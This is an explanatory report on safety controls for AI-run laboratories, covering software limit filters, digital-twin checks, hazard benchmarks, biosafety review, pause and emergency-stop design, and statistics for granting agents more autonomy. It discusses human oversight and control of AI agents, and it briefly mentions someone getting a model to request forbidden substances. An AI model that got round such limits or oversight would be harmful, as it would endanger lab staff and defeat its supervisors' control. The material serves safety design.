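Take $T_{\max} = 80$, $T_{\rm env} = 20$, $a = 1$, $b = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, with time in minutes. At 78 degrees, the heat-loss term is 0.01 × 58 = 0.58 and the warming term is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. If the agent requests a setting of 2, the filter cuts it to 0.78. The temperature then rises at 0.2 degrees a minute, slowing as it nears 80. Without the filter, the mixture would pass 80 degrees in about 85 seconds.

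If the agent had requested 0.5, the filter would have left the request alone. *Safe-SDL* calls this minimal intervention. With several controls and several limits, the software looks for the permitted command closest to the one the agent wanted:

$$u^* = \underset{u}{\operatorname{argmin}}\ \|u - u_{\rm AI}\|^2$$

where $u_{\rm AI}$ is the request and the search covers only commands that satisfy every limit.

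A larger $\gamma$ makes the filter act later. With $\gamma = 1$, the highest setting allowed at 78 degrees would be 2.58, so the request for 2 would go through unchanged. In theory the mixture would still never pass 80 degrees, because the filter would cut the power sharply over the last degree. But a thermometer takes readings at intervals and a heating block stays hot after the power drops, so a cautious engineer would choose a smaller $\gamma$.

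### A reaction the filter does not know about

The filter's guarantee holds only if the heater equation is right. Suppose the mixture starts to react and produces enough heat to warm itself by 1 degree a minute. The equation has no term for this heat, so the filter still allows the same settings. The table shows the result when the agent keeps requesting a setting of 2.

| Temperature | Setting the filter allows | Rise per minute the filter expects | Actual rise per minute with the reaction |
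|---|---|---|---|
| 60 degrees | 2.00 | 1.6 degrees | 2.6 degrees |
| 70 degrees | 1.50 | 1.0 degree | 2.0 degrees |
| 78 degrees | 0.78 | 0.2 degrees | 1.2 degrees |
| 80 degrees | 0.60 | 0 degrees | 1.0 degree |

Starting from 78 degrees, the mixture passes the limit in less than two minutes, even though the filter is working as designed. The filter responds to the rising temperature but doesn't turn the heater off completely until about 87 degrees. By then the reaction can keep heating the mixture without the heater. At a constant 1 degree a minute, it would heat the mixture towards 120 degrees, and most reactions speed up as they get hotter.

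Adding the missing heat to the equation helps if the reaction is mild. For a reaction that adds 0.3 degrees a minute, the corrected filter would allow a setting of 0.48 at 78 degrees and keep the mixture below 80, while the uncorrected one would let it settle at 83. No correction is enough for the stronger reaction, because the mixture loses only 0.6 degrees a minute to the room at 80 degrees and would go over the limit even with the heater off. Someone has to arrange active cooling, or a slower addition of the reagent as in the catalyst example, before that reaction starts.

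Some processes are too fast for a person to supervise. Flash Joule heating, which makes materials by passing a burst of current through them, can exceed 3,000 kelvin within milliseconds. For these processes, *Safe-SDL* recommends limiting the energy available. High-pressure vessels have relief valves and rupture disks (thin plates that burst before the vessel does), which work even if all the software has failed.

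### Tests on laboratory equipment

Little of this scheme has been tested on laboratory hardware in published work. *Safe-SDL* is mainly a design, and its developers plan to add results from working laboratories in a later version. The paper presents the catalyst example as a documented intervention on UniLabOS, an operating system for automated laboratories, but does not identify the reaction or the reactor. The mathematics of control barrier functions, which is well established in robotics, shows that the filter works when the equation is correct, but not how often a chemist's equation will be correct.

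Engineers can also prove that safety software always obeys a rule, such as stopping a robot within a set time when something comes too close. These proofs usually cover only a small part of a laboratory's code. Engineers still check the surrounding sensor drivers and communications through ordinary testing, so the proven software can still respond to a wrong sensor reading.

There is better evidence for the simulation step. Delley and colleagues at Google built a digital twin called VERID for a bench with a pipetting robot, a plate reader and a small robot arm. It tracks the volume in each well, the supply of pipette tips and the position of each container. Every block of commands must pass a simulated run, and the software checks it again against the current state of the bench just before the robot starts. In supervised runs, an operator's approval applied only to the exact script that had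 passed.

In one experiment, an agent tried to lower eight pipette tips into a trough at the same time. VERID blocked the move, preventing a collision, because the tips spanned 72.0 millimetres and the trough was 71.2 millimetres long. The agent switched to seven tips for mixing, which fitted.

The agent's fix then spoiled the measurements. The seven tips used for mixing kept a film of concentrated dye on their inner walls, which washed off into the wells and added about 41% more dye than intended. The eighth tip had stayed dry and delivered the right amount, so it looked faulty. The agent stopped the protocol, repeated the mixing with a different tip left dry, and found the cause when the apparent fault moved to that tip. VERID had checked volumes and shapes correctly, but it did not model liquid clinging to plastic.

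In another experiment, the initial protocol put the pipette tips at the very bottom of the wells. Each dye's concentration was supposed to halve at every step, but for most dyes it fell only by a factor of 1.4 to 1.5. The agent suspected poor mixing. A human operator watched the side-view video and found that dense dye was collecting at the bottom, and that some tips were partly blocked because they were pressing against the well floor.

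VERID has rules against hazardous combinations of chemicals, but these experiments used only food colouring and water. The tests therefore support using software limits to prevent mechanical mistakes such as collisions, but provide little evidence about whether software can prevent a toxic gas release or a runaway reaction. Three case studies are also too few to show how often the simulation would miss a dangerous command or refuse a safe one. *Safe-SDL* proposes that laboratories measure the rate of wrongful refusals. This is sensible because researchers will look for ways to switch off a filter that keeps blocking good experiments.

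### Recognising chemical hazards

The rules would matter less if AI models could reliably spot dangerous experiments. LabSafety Bench tests this ability by giving models laboratory scenarios and asking them to identify hazards, judge procedures and choose a response to an emergency. Gaulin reports in *New AI Safety Benchmarking Reveals Major Risks in Experimental Decision-Making* that many leading models had trouble identifying hazards and predicting unsafe outcomes in realistic scenarios.

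A newer test, *LabOPBench* (2026), covers more recent models and includes 21 items on experiment safety, for which each model gets two scores. GPT-5.5 did best, with 43% and 51%. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 33% and 41%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 29% and 27%. The ranking is unreliable because each item is worth almost five percentage points, but the low scores overall are more informative. Claude Opus 4.7 scored about 86% on items about experiment notes and about 55% on experiment plans, so a model that keeps good notes and writes a fair plan can still be poor at judging whether the plan is safe. The leading companies have since released stronger models, which would probably do better.

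Vision causes further problems. *LABSHIELD* (2026), which tests how models perceive and plan in laboratories, attributes part of their difficulty with hazards to transparent equipment. Much of the equipment in a chemistry laboratory is glass, and a model that fails to detect a beaker cannot warn that the robot is about to knock it over.

Several groups have built separate safety agents or tools to check what a general model proposes. ChemCrow, a chemistry agent from 2023, compares requested substances with lists of controlled chemicals and looks up whether they are classed as explosive. SciGuard sits between the user and the model. According to Nanowerk (2025), it assesses the intent of a request, consults guidelines, regulations and chemical safety databases, and allows or blocks the model's answer. It allows a full answer to a question about handling a common solvent, but not to a request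 to make a banned compound.

Liu and colleagues suggest adding El Agente Seguro, a chemical-safety agent from June 2026 that several of them helped develop, to the Toronto system, but they have not yet connected it. It would assess a campaign's hazards before a researcher approves the limits. This check will matter more at the next stage they plan, in which the Toronto system's agent chooses new reaction conditions and an operator or a machine prepares them. The initial check would then have to cover every combination the limits allow, or the system would have to repeat it for each new reaction.

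Any tool that relies on chemical databases inherits their gaps. *Lies of Omission in Safety Data Sheets*, from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, warns that a chemical may have hazards that its safety data sheet does not mention. An agent that treats a blank entry as safe will approve experiments that an experienced chemist would question. A better rule is for the agent to ask a person when data is missing.

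Laboratories already have procedures for assessing hazards. The University of Waterloo's *Health and Safety* guidance requires everyone who works in its chemical engineering laboratories to have a safety report. The researcher lists the project's hazards and the precautions against them, and a supervisor reviews the report before work starts. Assessing hazards is harder at the Molecular Foundry, a research facility at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Hundreds of visiting researchers work in its chemistry laboratories each year, many of them students, and some want to try reactions with little precedent in the scientific literature (Hatt, 2023). The Foundry's staff have developed their own system for identifying and reducing the hazards.

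An autonomous laboratory can use the same kind of review, but the report given to the supervisor has to describe a range of experiments instead of one. The supervisor can consider the worst case in a range such as "oxidation of p-toluidine with one of six oxidants, at up to four equivalents", whereas "optimise the yield" specifies no conditions to assess. If the supervisor accepts up to four equivalents of an oxidant, a software rule can reject any experiment that would use more.

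### Whether anyone should run the experiment

Rules about temperature or volume cannot establish whether an experiment should be run. Delley and colleagues separate operational safety, which covers collisions, overflows, contamination and hazardous reactions on the bench, from biosecurity, which covers the accidental or deliberate creation of dangerous biological material. A robot that works well can do more harm if it is producing a dangerous pathogen, and it may break no operating limit when it does so in a sealed cabinet.

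*Molecular LLM Agents* notes the same problem in chemistry, where the abilities that help an agent design medicines could also help it design highly toxic compounds. The user's purpose may not be clear from any single command.

Software can do part of the screening. *Safe-SDL* proposes a list of permitted materials, enforced separately from the AI model, so that forbidden substances stay blocked even if someone gets the model to request them. Delley and colleagues plan to have VERID recognise protocols that make new DNA or RNA and send them to a separate screening service before they run. They have not yet reported testing this, and their dye experiments gave them no opportunity to do so.

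People are better placed than software to ask who wants the experiment and why. In *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories*, which considers how universities could run automated laboratories as shared facilities, Fox and Martens (2026) argue that a cloud laboratory can review an experiment at submission, because a remote customer has to send the full protocol before any robot moves. The facility can then screen the protocol, the reagents and any DNA sequences in the order. Companies that make DNA to order already screen sequences this way.

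The facility can also vet its users by checking their identity and institutional affiliation. It can then use access tiers to limit what each user may do according to the risk. A new customer might run a standard protein test immediately but need further review before working with an infectious organism. Fox and Martens prefer tiers to blanket restrictions because cloud laboratories give researchers at smaller institutions access to equipment they could not afford. Emerald Cloud Lab, a commercial service, authenticates its users and, according to *Safe-SDL*, checks each command against the experiments it has authorised.

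Review at submission works best when the customer has already decided on the experiment. If an agent will choose the experiments later, Fox and Martens want the system itself to restrict objectives, reagents and steps, and to stop for a person before any high-risk action. The reviewer must also work out the most dangerous experiment the agent could choose under those limits, which is harder than judging one protocol.

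### The biosafety committee's veto

Many institutions already have a biosafety committee that reviews research involving hazardous organisms or engineered genetic material and can refuse to approve it. In the United States, the National Institutes of Health has long required institutions that receive its funding for research with engineered DNA to get committee approval before starting many such experiments. Where approval is required, the committee can veto an experiment simply by withholding it.

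Committee review differs from a chemist approving their own agent's campaign because the committee's members do not all depend on the result. Fox and Martens recommend extending these committees' oversight, and the existing rules for research that could be misused and for work on certain pathogens, to automated laboratories instead of creating a new body. They want responsibility to stay with identifiable investigators and committees.

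The main difficulty is that a committee with scheduled meetings cannot rule on each experiment an agent picks between them. It can instead approve a range of experiments in advance, defined by named organisms, permitted genetic changes and a required level of containment, for example. The laboratory's software can then enforce whichever of these limits it can check and send any experiment outside them back to the committee. Software can easily detect a change of organism if the inventory is accurate. A gradual change in the purpose of the experiments is much harder to detect, so the committee may also need to review results periodically.

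A committee can refuse only the work that reaches it. Fox and Martens set facilities the target of reviewing every submission within the scope of their rules and keeping a complete audit trail from the day they open. Someone must still decide what is in scope. If only the researcher decides, a mistaken "no" on a form can let the work bypass the committee unnoticed. A facility can reduce this risk by having software flag submissions that involve particular organisms or genetic material, regardless of the researcher's answer.

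The committee also deals mainly with biological hazards. A campaign that might produce a very toxic chemical could satisfy every biosafety rule without the committee ever reviewing it. The decision would then be left to the supervisor who reads the safety report or to the facility's staff, who may be under pressure to keep the instruments busy.

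## Pausing or stopping an experiment in progress

A plan that passes every check can still go wrong once the robot is working. A pump fails, a pipette tip falls off, or a reaction gives off more heat than expected. A pause has six steps: something detects the problem, a person or a rule decides to pause, the system blocks new commands, running operations finish or stop partway, the materials reach a safe state, and someone authorises the work to resume or abandons it.

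### A pause from detection to restart

In July 2026 an agent called Óptima was running a campaign on RoboChem-Flex, a robot that pumps small portions of reaction mixture past a lamp and measures the product. *La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reproduces much of the operator's conversation with the agent, including a pause. In the 17th measurement, the robot's analysis software calculated a yield of 25% but marked the analysis as failed. The program supervising the campaign kept the result out of the optimisation model, paused the campaign and submitted nothing further. Óptima offered to discard the result, accept it if an expert trusted the measurement, or repeat the experiment. The operator chose to repeat it, and the campaign resumed under the same conditions.

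This pause was easy because the reaction had finished by the time the fault appeared. In other cases, any of the six steps can be slow.

| Step | Who or what can trigger it | How long it may take |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A sensor, a monitoring program or a person | Milliseconds for a collision sensor, minutes for a program that checks at intervals, days for a fault that shows only in the results |
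| Decision to pause | A rule in the software, the operator, or anyone near a stop button | Under a second for a rule or a button within reach, much longer if someone has to wake up and log in |
| Blocking new commands | The control software | Usually under a second after the decision |
| Ending running operations | The instrument, or a person at its controls | A fraction of a second for a robot arm, about an hour for a RoboChem-Flex experiment left to finish |
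| Reaching a safe state | Cooling and other equipment that stays on, or a person at the bench | Seconds to hours, depending on the materials |
| Resuming or abandoning | The operator, or safety staff after a serious incident | Minutes to days |

Óptima's program checked the robot every few minutes, so it could detect a failed run quickly. But it allowed six hours before a run timed out, so a run that hung could have gone unnoticed for much of a working day. The operator also asked for a halt if the yield was zero five or six times in a row. The agent set the limit at five, or about five hours of experiments. The rule never took effect, because only two experiments in the campaign gave a zero yield.

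Anyone who sees a problem should be able to stop the work, but only an authorised person should restart it. A mistaken stop usually wastes some samples, while a mistaken restart can injure someone. Óptima followed this pattern earlier in the campaign. One run had failed because of an invalid instrument setting, and an old monitoring program had already queued another with the same setting. Without waiting for permission, the agent asked the robot to stop. The operator then told the agent to correct the settings without starting anything, and gave a separate instruction to restart.

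Some robots restart by themselves. *RoboBRIDGE* (2026) describes a control framework that halts a robot when a quick check detects a failure with enough confidence. A second model then diagnoses the cause and chooses whether to repeat the movement, recalculate the path, make a new plan or examine the scene again before continuing. This is reasonable for a missed grasp, but if the robot missed because the vial had broken, a person should look at the bench before anything moves.

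The handover to that person can fail. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026) calls for a robot to remain in a safe state and alert the operator if it cannot transfer control properly. It also calls for giving the operator enough data to confirm or rule out possible causes. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (2026) adds lost communication and low confidence to the reasons for moving to a safe state. Óptima's operator needed more than a "run failed" message to choose between the three options. The agent also reported the yield and the position and width of the product's peak, and noted that the peak was unusually wide.

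### Why halting software does not halt matter

Suppose a pump adds a reagent at a steady rate over 30 minutes to a flask that a cooling jacket keeps at 60 degrees. The full dose would warm the mixture by 150 degrees if no heat escaped. When the agent pauses, the pump stops, but any unreacted reagent in the flask goes on reacting. Let $f$ be the unreacted amount as a share of the full dose, and $k$ the rate at which it reacts per minute. The pump adds one thirtieth of the dose each minute, so

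$$\frac{df}{dt} = \frac{1}{30} - kf, \qquad f(t) = \frac{1 - e^{-kt}}{30k}$$

With $k = 0.1$, a pause after ten minutes leaves 21% of the dose unreacted. If the cooling stops at the same moment, that reagent can heat the mixture by 32 degrees, to 92. With $k = 1$, only 3% is left and the rise is 5 degrees. The slower reaction is more dangerous to interrupt because more unreacted reagent builds up in the flask.

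A button that cuts power to the whole bench would stop the coolant pump and cause this temperature rise. A pause should stop the addition of reagent but keep the stirrer and cooling on. In the slow case, nine tenths of the leftover reagent takes another 23 minutes to react, so the flask becomes safe long after the software shows that it has paused.

Living cells also remain active when the robot stops. Human cells usually grow under a liquid medium that supplies nutrients. To refresh the medium, a robot removes the old liquid and adds new. If it pauses between those two steps, the cells begin to dry out within minutes.

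*BioMARS* (2025), which describes a robotic system for biological experiments, lists 14 errors for an inspecting agent to look for. They include a missing pipette tip, a closed lid and a dish platform at the wrong height, which makes the liquid overflow. If the agent notices a missing tip before the robot removes the old medium, the robot can wait because the cells are still covered. If the tip comes off while the robot is adding the new medium, waiting may kill the culture. It is probably better to fit another tip, finish adding the medium and return the dish to the incubator. The cells can stay there safely for hours or days, but they eventually use up the medium.

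A robot arm can stop almost at once, but liquid in an open flask it is carrying keeps moving and may spill. If the arm loses power, a joint without a brake can sag, and some grippers open and drop their load. Dropping a flask of hot solvent can start a fire, which is a much more serious hazard than dropping a sealed tube of powder.

### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories, which differ in whether and when they cut power to the moving parts.

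| Category | What happens to the power | Laboratory case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The machine loses power at once | A syringe pump feeding reagent into a flask: the screw that drives the plunger holds it in place, so the flow stops without power |
| 1 | Power stays on for a controlled stop, then goes off | A centrifuge: the motor brakes the rotor, which might otherwise coast for minutes |
| 2 | Power stays on during and after a controlled stop | An arm carrying an open flask: it slows smoothly, and its motors and gripper go on holding the flask |

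The standard requires an emergency stop to be category 0 or 1, because a motor that still has power could move unexpectedly. An arm can therefore hold a flask under power during an ordinary pause but not after an emergency stop. To protect the flask after an emergency stop or in a power cut, the arm needs joint brakes that engage and a gripper that stays closed when the power goes off. Releasing the emergency stop must not restart the machine, which has to wait for a separate start command.

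An engineer has to choose a response for each device, because any single response would be wrong for some of them. In the cooling example, the reagent pump should stop at once, but the coolant pump should keep running.

### Stop and emergency stop in Toronto

The Toronto system, whose agent chose samples for a chemical analyser, has two stop controls in its chat room. According to Liu and colleagues, the Stop control cancels the agent's current turn (its work in response to the latest message or result). The researcher can then abandon the campaign. The emergency stop (E-STOP) withdraws the agent's permission to act and blocks new submissions. It also holds back the automatic messages that wake the agent when a measurement finishes, until someone deliberately releases the stop.

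Which control a researcher uses matters because of these wake-up messages. If they pressed Stop during an injection and did nothing else, the finished measurement would presumably wake the agent, and the campaign would continue.

Neither control interrupts an injection under way. This is sensible for a measurement that takes seven minutes and uses a fifth of a microlitre of sample. But the emergency stop does not cut power, so it is not an emergency stop as IEC 60204-1 defines one, and its name could mislead someone in a hurry. If a researcher saw solvent leaking from a tube and pressed E-STOP, up to 4 millilitres more could leak before the run ended, because the pumps deliver 0.6 millilitres a minute. To stop the flow at once, the researcher would have to use the instrument's own controls. Letting the current operation finish will be riskier if the team connects the agent to machines that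 prepare reactions, because the operation might be the addition of a reagent.

Nobody used either control during the physical campaign. Liu and colleagues have also not tested a campaign in which a preset condition pauses the work and a person decides whether to resume or abort.

A proper test would use harmless liquids and create faults deliberately while the agent is analysing a result, while a submission is on its way to the instrument, and during an injection. Some trials should have runs waiting in the instrument's queue, which can hold 20. If the emergency stop left a full queue to run, the instrument would keep working for at least two hours and twenty minutes. The testers should also restart the agent's software during a stop, to check that the stop remains in force when the system rebuilds the campaign from saved records.

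In a test of the pause procedure, the person who responds should not be one of the system's builders, and some of the alerts should come at night. The testers would record the time from the fault to the alert, to the decision and to the equipment's last movement, and then check the condition of the samples. They should test both restarting and abandoning the campaign, to check that the agent doesn't repeat or skip an injection by mistake after a restart or resume a campaign that was abandoned.

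If a stop works in all of 20 independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. Bringing that limit down to 1% would take about 300 trials without a failure. The Toronto team already has a simulated instrument with the same queue and access rules as the real one, so it could run most of these trials in software and reserve physical tests for the alerts, the people and the hardware.

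### AutoDNA and the person outside the loop

In November 2026, scientists disagreed publicly about how much supervision an autonomous biology laboratory needs. AutoDNA, built at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and described in *Nature* on 4 November, takes requests in ordinary language. Its agents search the literature, choose reagents, design a protocol, write the instrument code, run the experiment and revise the plan (江, 2026, *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世*). In one demonstration, it stored digital information in DNA and read it back correctly, using 11,382 hardware operations.

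An earlier paper, *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), describes the whole workflow as running "without human intervention". The agents did make some decisions to stop. While improving a method of making DNA, they raised the yield of each step to about 98%, then tried to shorten the reaction, and ended the optimisation when the yield fell. They based this decision on the results rather than on safety.

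The synthetic biologist Julius Lucks doubted that people supervise the laboratory closely enough, telling *Nature*'s reporter Heidi Ledford, "You set up this operation, and then you're not in the loop." Haibo Chen, one of AutoDNA's developers, replied that the laboratory would need a dedicated biosafety and biosecurity plan, with explicit steps for human authorisation and the ability to monitor and pause experiments in progress. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) quotes the exchange.

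Chen's reply seems to concede much of Lucks's point, since it describes controls to add. Turner notes that people built the AutoDNA laboratory, prepared reagents, restocked supplies, helped with a few equipment failures and interpreted some results. But a technician who frees a stuck tube may not know which experiment it belongs to or whether that experiment should continue. The demonstrations posed limited risk because they involved only DNA and RNA, not live cells or animals.

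Approving all 11,382 operations at ten seconds each would take almost 32 hours. Requiring authorisation at a few points, such as before the system makes a new DNA sequence or starts a long run, would be much more practical. Operators could then pause the system to deal with faults that arise between those points.

AutoDNA's scheduling would make a pause harder to design. In one test, the software merged two similar protocols so that a multi-channel pipette could serve both, which helped cut the total time from 1,435 minutes to 399. Halting one of two merged experiments could also halt the other. The agents can also rewrite a protocol to use a different instrument when the planned one is busy. If an operator stopped a heater because of a problem with the sample, the software might treat the heater as occupied and send the sample to another machine. The operator therefore needs to be able to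 halt an individual device and also to halt an experiment, whichever machine it is on.

### Supervising from outside the room

Salazar-Villacis and Benyahia (2026), in *The ADePT framework for assessing autonomous laboratory robotics*, foresee laboratories with only robots inside and people supervising remotely. They find that most current robotic platforms have little ability to handle errors by themselves. Until that improves, supervisors will have to deal with many faults through cameras and a keyboard.

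Students at Berkeley's A-Lab may log in from home to fix a fault, but some of the lab's equipment was not designed for remote control. Scientific American reports that the team once had to attach a fake finger to a machine so that the robots could start it. A supervisor at home can stop such a machine only if the finger also reaches the stop button or someone has fitted a remote switch.

RoboChem-Flex requires one in-person check before chemistry begins. A technician must confirm the position of the vials at the robot's own computer, and the remote agent cannot do this. People in the laboratory can also open a status screen showing the same information the agent receives. Without it, someone standing beside the robot might not know that a campaign was running or what would happen next.

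Remote supervision also depends on alerts that people will read. Óptima's operator asked it to report only important changes, which would reduce the messages from hundreds of lines a day to between 20 and 80. The agent also sent a message every half hour to show that monitoring was still working. This lets people tell whether a quiet channel means that everything is fine or that the monitor has crashed, provided they notice when the message doesn't arrive.

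Some faults leave no time for a remote decision. In the slow reaction described earlier, half of the 32-degree rise would occur within about seven minutes of losing cooling. A person who needs ten minutes to wake up, log in and find the right camera would be too late. The software has to stop adding reagent and start any backup cooling by itself. The person can then decide what to do with the flask.

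### Failures that nobody notices

A robot can also keep working normally while producing bad data. Möller and colleagues had Óptima use another robot, RAISE, to find a mixture of ethanol and soap-like molecules that would form droplets with a contact angle of 65 degrees, measured where the droplet's edge meets the surface beneath it. During the campaign, the light behind the droplet shifted slightly, and the image software could no longer find the droplet's outline in two measurements and returned no value for either.

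The campaign program recorded each missing value as 180 degrees, a very poor result. Both mixtures were close to the best ones so far, so the optimisation model learned to avoid a promising region. The experimentalist traced the fault to the light, but nobody told the agent, Óptima, during the campaign. It later recognised from the results that a failed measurement should count as missing data. With the operator's approval, it started a new campaign from the 18 valid measurements and changed the program to retry a failed measurement up to twice and leave it out if it still failed. The next five measurements worked. Over the whole experiment, the best angle improved from 71.4 to 67.8 degrees, still short of the target.

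The agent could not have found the physical cause from the numbers alone. Möller and colleagues conclude that agents need access to sensor data and the state of the equipment. A simple rule to pause after a missing value would also have helped, because it would have made someone look at the camera and the data together.

Other faults leave no missing value. *LabRobFail* (2026), a test of how well models analyse robot failures in chemistry laboratories, covers 11 types of failure. They include slipping objects and incomplete movements, which sensors on the robot may detect, but also omitted steps and steps in the wrong order. A robot can make every movement correctly and still leave out a reagent. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* therefore recommends that instruments report evidence that software can check. For instance, a balance could confirm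 that a vial became heavier when the robot was supposed to fill it.

Gradual drift needs a different check, such as a control sample with a known result. If a laboratory runs a control after every 20 experiments and pauses when the control gives the wrong result, at most 20 results are in doubt each time. Slow detection matters more on fast equipment. A fault that goes unnoticed for eight hours spoils about eight experiments on RoboChem-Flex, but it could spoil 480 on RAISE, which can make one measurement a minute.

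### The harm that needless stops can do

More sensitive detection also produces more false alarms, and these add up over a long run. If a detector wrongly halted one operation in every thousand, it would interrupt AutoDNA's 11,382-operation run about 11 times. To give the run a 90% chance of finishing without a false alarm, the detector could wrongly halt only about one operation in 108,000.

Interrupting an experiment can damage it. One of AutoDNA's tests looks for a genetic sequence by copying it at 39 degrees and measuring the fluorescence every five minutes. A sample counts as positive if its brightness exceeds a set threshold. If the robot pauses while the tubes stay warm, the reaction continues, and a sample that would have stayed below the threshold may have time to cross it. The result would look valid unless the record showed the pause. The operator should normally repeat the test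 after a pause like this.

Needless stops also waste equipment time. RoboChem-Flex was idle for 94 of the campaign's 128 hours, mostly because of nights and a 45-hour stop to prepare hardware. This gives an idea of how much time a laboratory can lose when a robot has to wait for people, though Möller and colleagues do not attribute the idle time to false alarms. If most alarms are false, staff may also start to dismiss them without looking or raise the threshold until the alarms stop.

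The threshold for stopping an experiment should depend on what could happen if the alarm is real. A laboratory should stop adding reagent at the first sign of a runaway reaction, even if the sensor is often wrong, because a fire is much worse than a lost batch. It can wait longer before stopping over a disappointing yield. When Óptima's first valid run gave a yield of zero, the operator asked the agent to examine the raw measurement while the campaign continued. The agent found a strong signal from another substance but no clear sign of the product, so the instrument was probably working and the reaction had failed. The next experiment gave a yield of 30%.

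## Reducing human review as a system proves reliable

Checking every plan makes sense when a system is new, but becomes hard to justify if the system keeps planning the same kind of experiment well. Under graduated autonomy, people review a system's work closely at first and give it more freedom, within set limits, as it builds a record of reliable work.

### Levels of autonomy

*Safe-SDL* divides the range into six levels.

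| Level | What the system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Manual | Gives advice | Control everything |
| 1: Assisted | Carries out steps | Approve each step |
| 2: Human on the loop | Runs experiments | Watch continuously and intervene if necessary |
| 3: Bounded autonomy | Runs by itself within strict limits | Stand by |
| 4: Supervised autonomy | Runs by itself for long periods | Check periodically |
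| 5: Full autonomy | Works independently (a theoretical endpoint) | Nothing |

The Toronto campaign, in which an agent chose measurements for more than eight hours without a message from the researcher, was roughly at level 3.

To move from level 2 to level 3, a system needs enough incident-free operation to support its safety claims statistically. *Safe-SDL* puts this at "typically hundreds of successful operations". An incident or a breached limit automatically moves the system to a lower level, and it can advance again only after people have found the cause and checked the fix.

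If each pipette movement counts as an operation, a system like AutoDNA, which used more than 11,000 operations in one demonstration, could qualify for level 3 before finishing its first experiment. Counting complete experiments is safer because many hazards arise from the order of the steps.

An international meeting on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026 reached a consensus that people can't approve every step of a long task. It recommended placing human decisions at defined points, chosen according to an action's risk, sensitivity and reversibility. Developers can then use performance data to decide when to relax approval requirements. By this standard, an agent that has chosen hundreds of measurements well could stop asking for approval of measurements, but it should still ask before adding a reagent that can't be removed.

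An agent can be given freedom separately for each type of task. *Soei* (2026) proposes such a scheme for coding agents. A laboratory could do the same, with the same agent at level 3 for measurements and level 1 for heating.

Demoting a system to closer human review should be quicker than promoting it to greater autonomy. In *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that combine people and AI, any team member can demote a system without formal approval, while each promotion takes at least three to eight work cycles with few errors. Stopping a robot should likewise be quicker than restarting it. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) suggests a waiting period before permissions return, to keep a system from switching repeatedly between levels. Its experiments showed an agent losing and recovering permissions, but did not test whether an agent can safely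 earn new ones over time.

### What a clean record can show

Suppose each run has the same probability $p$ of an incident, and the runs are independent. The probability of $n$ clean runs in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the incident rate is the value of $p$ at which a record this clean would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

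The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 clean runs, the record rules out only incident rates above about 1%. "Hundreds" of runs could mean a bound of 1.5% (200 runs) or 0.33% (900 runs). If none of the 31 injections in Toronto counted as an incident, they would rule out only rates above about 9%.

The bound is the highest rate that fits the record reasonably well, and the true rate may be far lower. But a system with a true rate of 1% would have a 95% chance of at least one incident in its next 300 runs. One incident in the record raises the number of runs needed to rule out rates above 1% from 300 to about 470.

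*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, 2026) applies this calculation to software agents. Taneja and Weber work for a company that sells a tool for controlling such agents, but anyone can check the arithmetic. A rule that frees an agent from review after ten clean approvals leaves failure rates of up to 25.9% possible. Ruling out rates above 5% takes 59 clean approvals in a row. If each failure resets the count, an agent that does fail 5% of the time will need about 392 checks on average to reach 59.

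### Rare but severe harms

An incident rate of 1% may be acceptable if an incident means a spoiled plate, but not if it means a fire. A laboratory needs about 30,000 runs without an incident to rule out rates above one in 10,000. At 50 reactions a day, that would take 600 days, and the laboratory would probably have changed its AI model several times by then. Ruling out rates above one in a million would take three million runs, or about 164 years.

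Collecting the evidence can also cause fires. If the true rate were one in 10,000, the laboratory would expect three during its 30,000 runs. Even a successful demonstration might not be enough, because a rate of one in 10,000 means almost two fires a year at 50 reactions a day.

Laboratories therefore need evidence besides the record of past runs. They can reduce the possible harm by using smaller quantities or limiting the available energy, and they can test safeguards by creating faults with harmless materials. Suppose a fire can start only if an automatic cut-off and a backup cooling system both fail. If each works in all of 300 separate tests, its failure rate is probably below 1%. If the failures are independent, both would fail together less than about once in 10,000 times they were needed. Establishing this takes 600 tests instead of 30,000.

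The weak point is the assumption that the two safeguards fail independently, because a power cut could disable both at once. Testing them separately would not reveal this. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which studies statistical certificates for AI agents, warns that such bounds hold only under assumptions that audits do not test, and that changing those assumptions can change the result substantially.

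It is better to keep human approval permanently for some actions. Taneja and Weber's software sorts actions into 33 classes, and 13 of them, including destructive commands and access to passwords, can never become exempt from review through a good record. A laboratory's list of such actions might include work with a dangerous pathogen, the release of a toxic gas, or the first large batch of a reaction that gives off a lot of heat.

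### What weakens the record

The $3/n$ rule assumes independent runs, but laboratory runs often share a reagent bottle, a calibration or a room temperature. Suppose 300 runs come from ten batches of 30, and a bad bottle would cause an incident in every run of its batch. For that hazard, the laboratory has ten trials instead of 300, and the bound is 26% instead of 1%. Spreading the runs over more bottles, days and operators gives better evidence than just adding runs.

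The record also leaves out incidents that nobody detected. If monitoring catches only half of all incidents, 300 apparently clean runs give an upper bound of about 2% on the incident rate. Google's dye experiment would have looked clean without the measurements, because the software had approved the robot's movements. *Safe-SDL* recommends that laboratories also report near misses. Near misses are more common than incidents and share many of their causes, so a worsening trend should show up in them sooner.

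Taneja and Weber point out that if a person approved every run, the record measures the agent and the reviewer together. Suppose the reviewer stops 80% of dangerous plans. If the approved runs rule out incident rates above 1%, the rate without the reviewer could still be 5%, because four out of five dangerous plans never ran. This is a serious problem because the record is meant to help decide whether to remove the reviewer.

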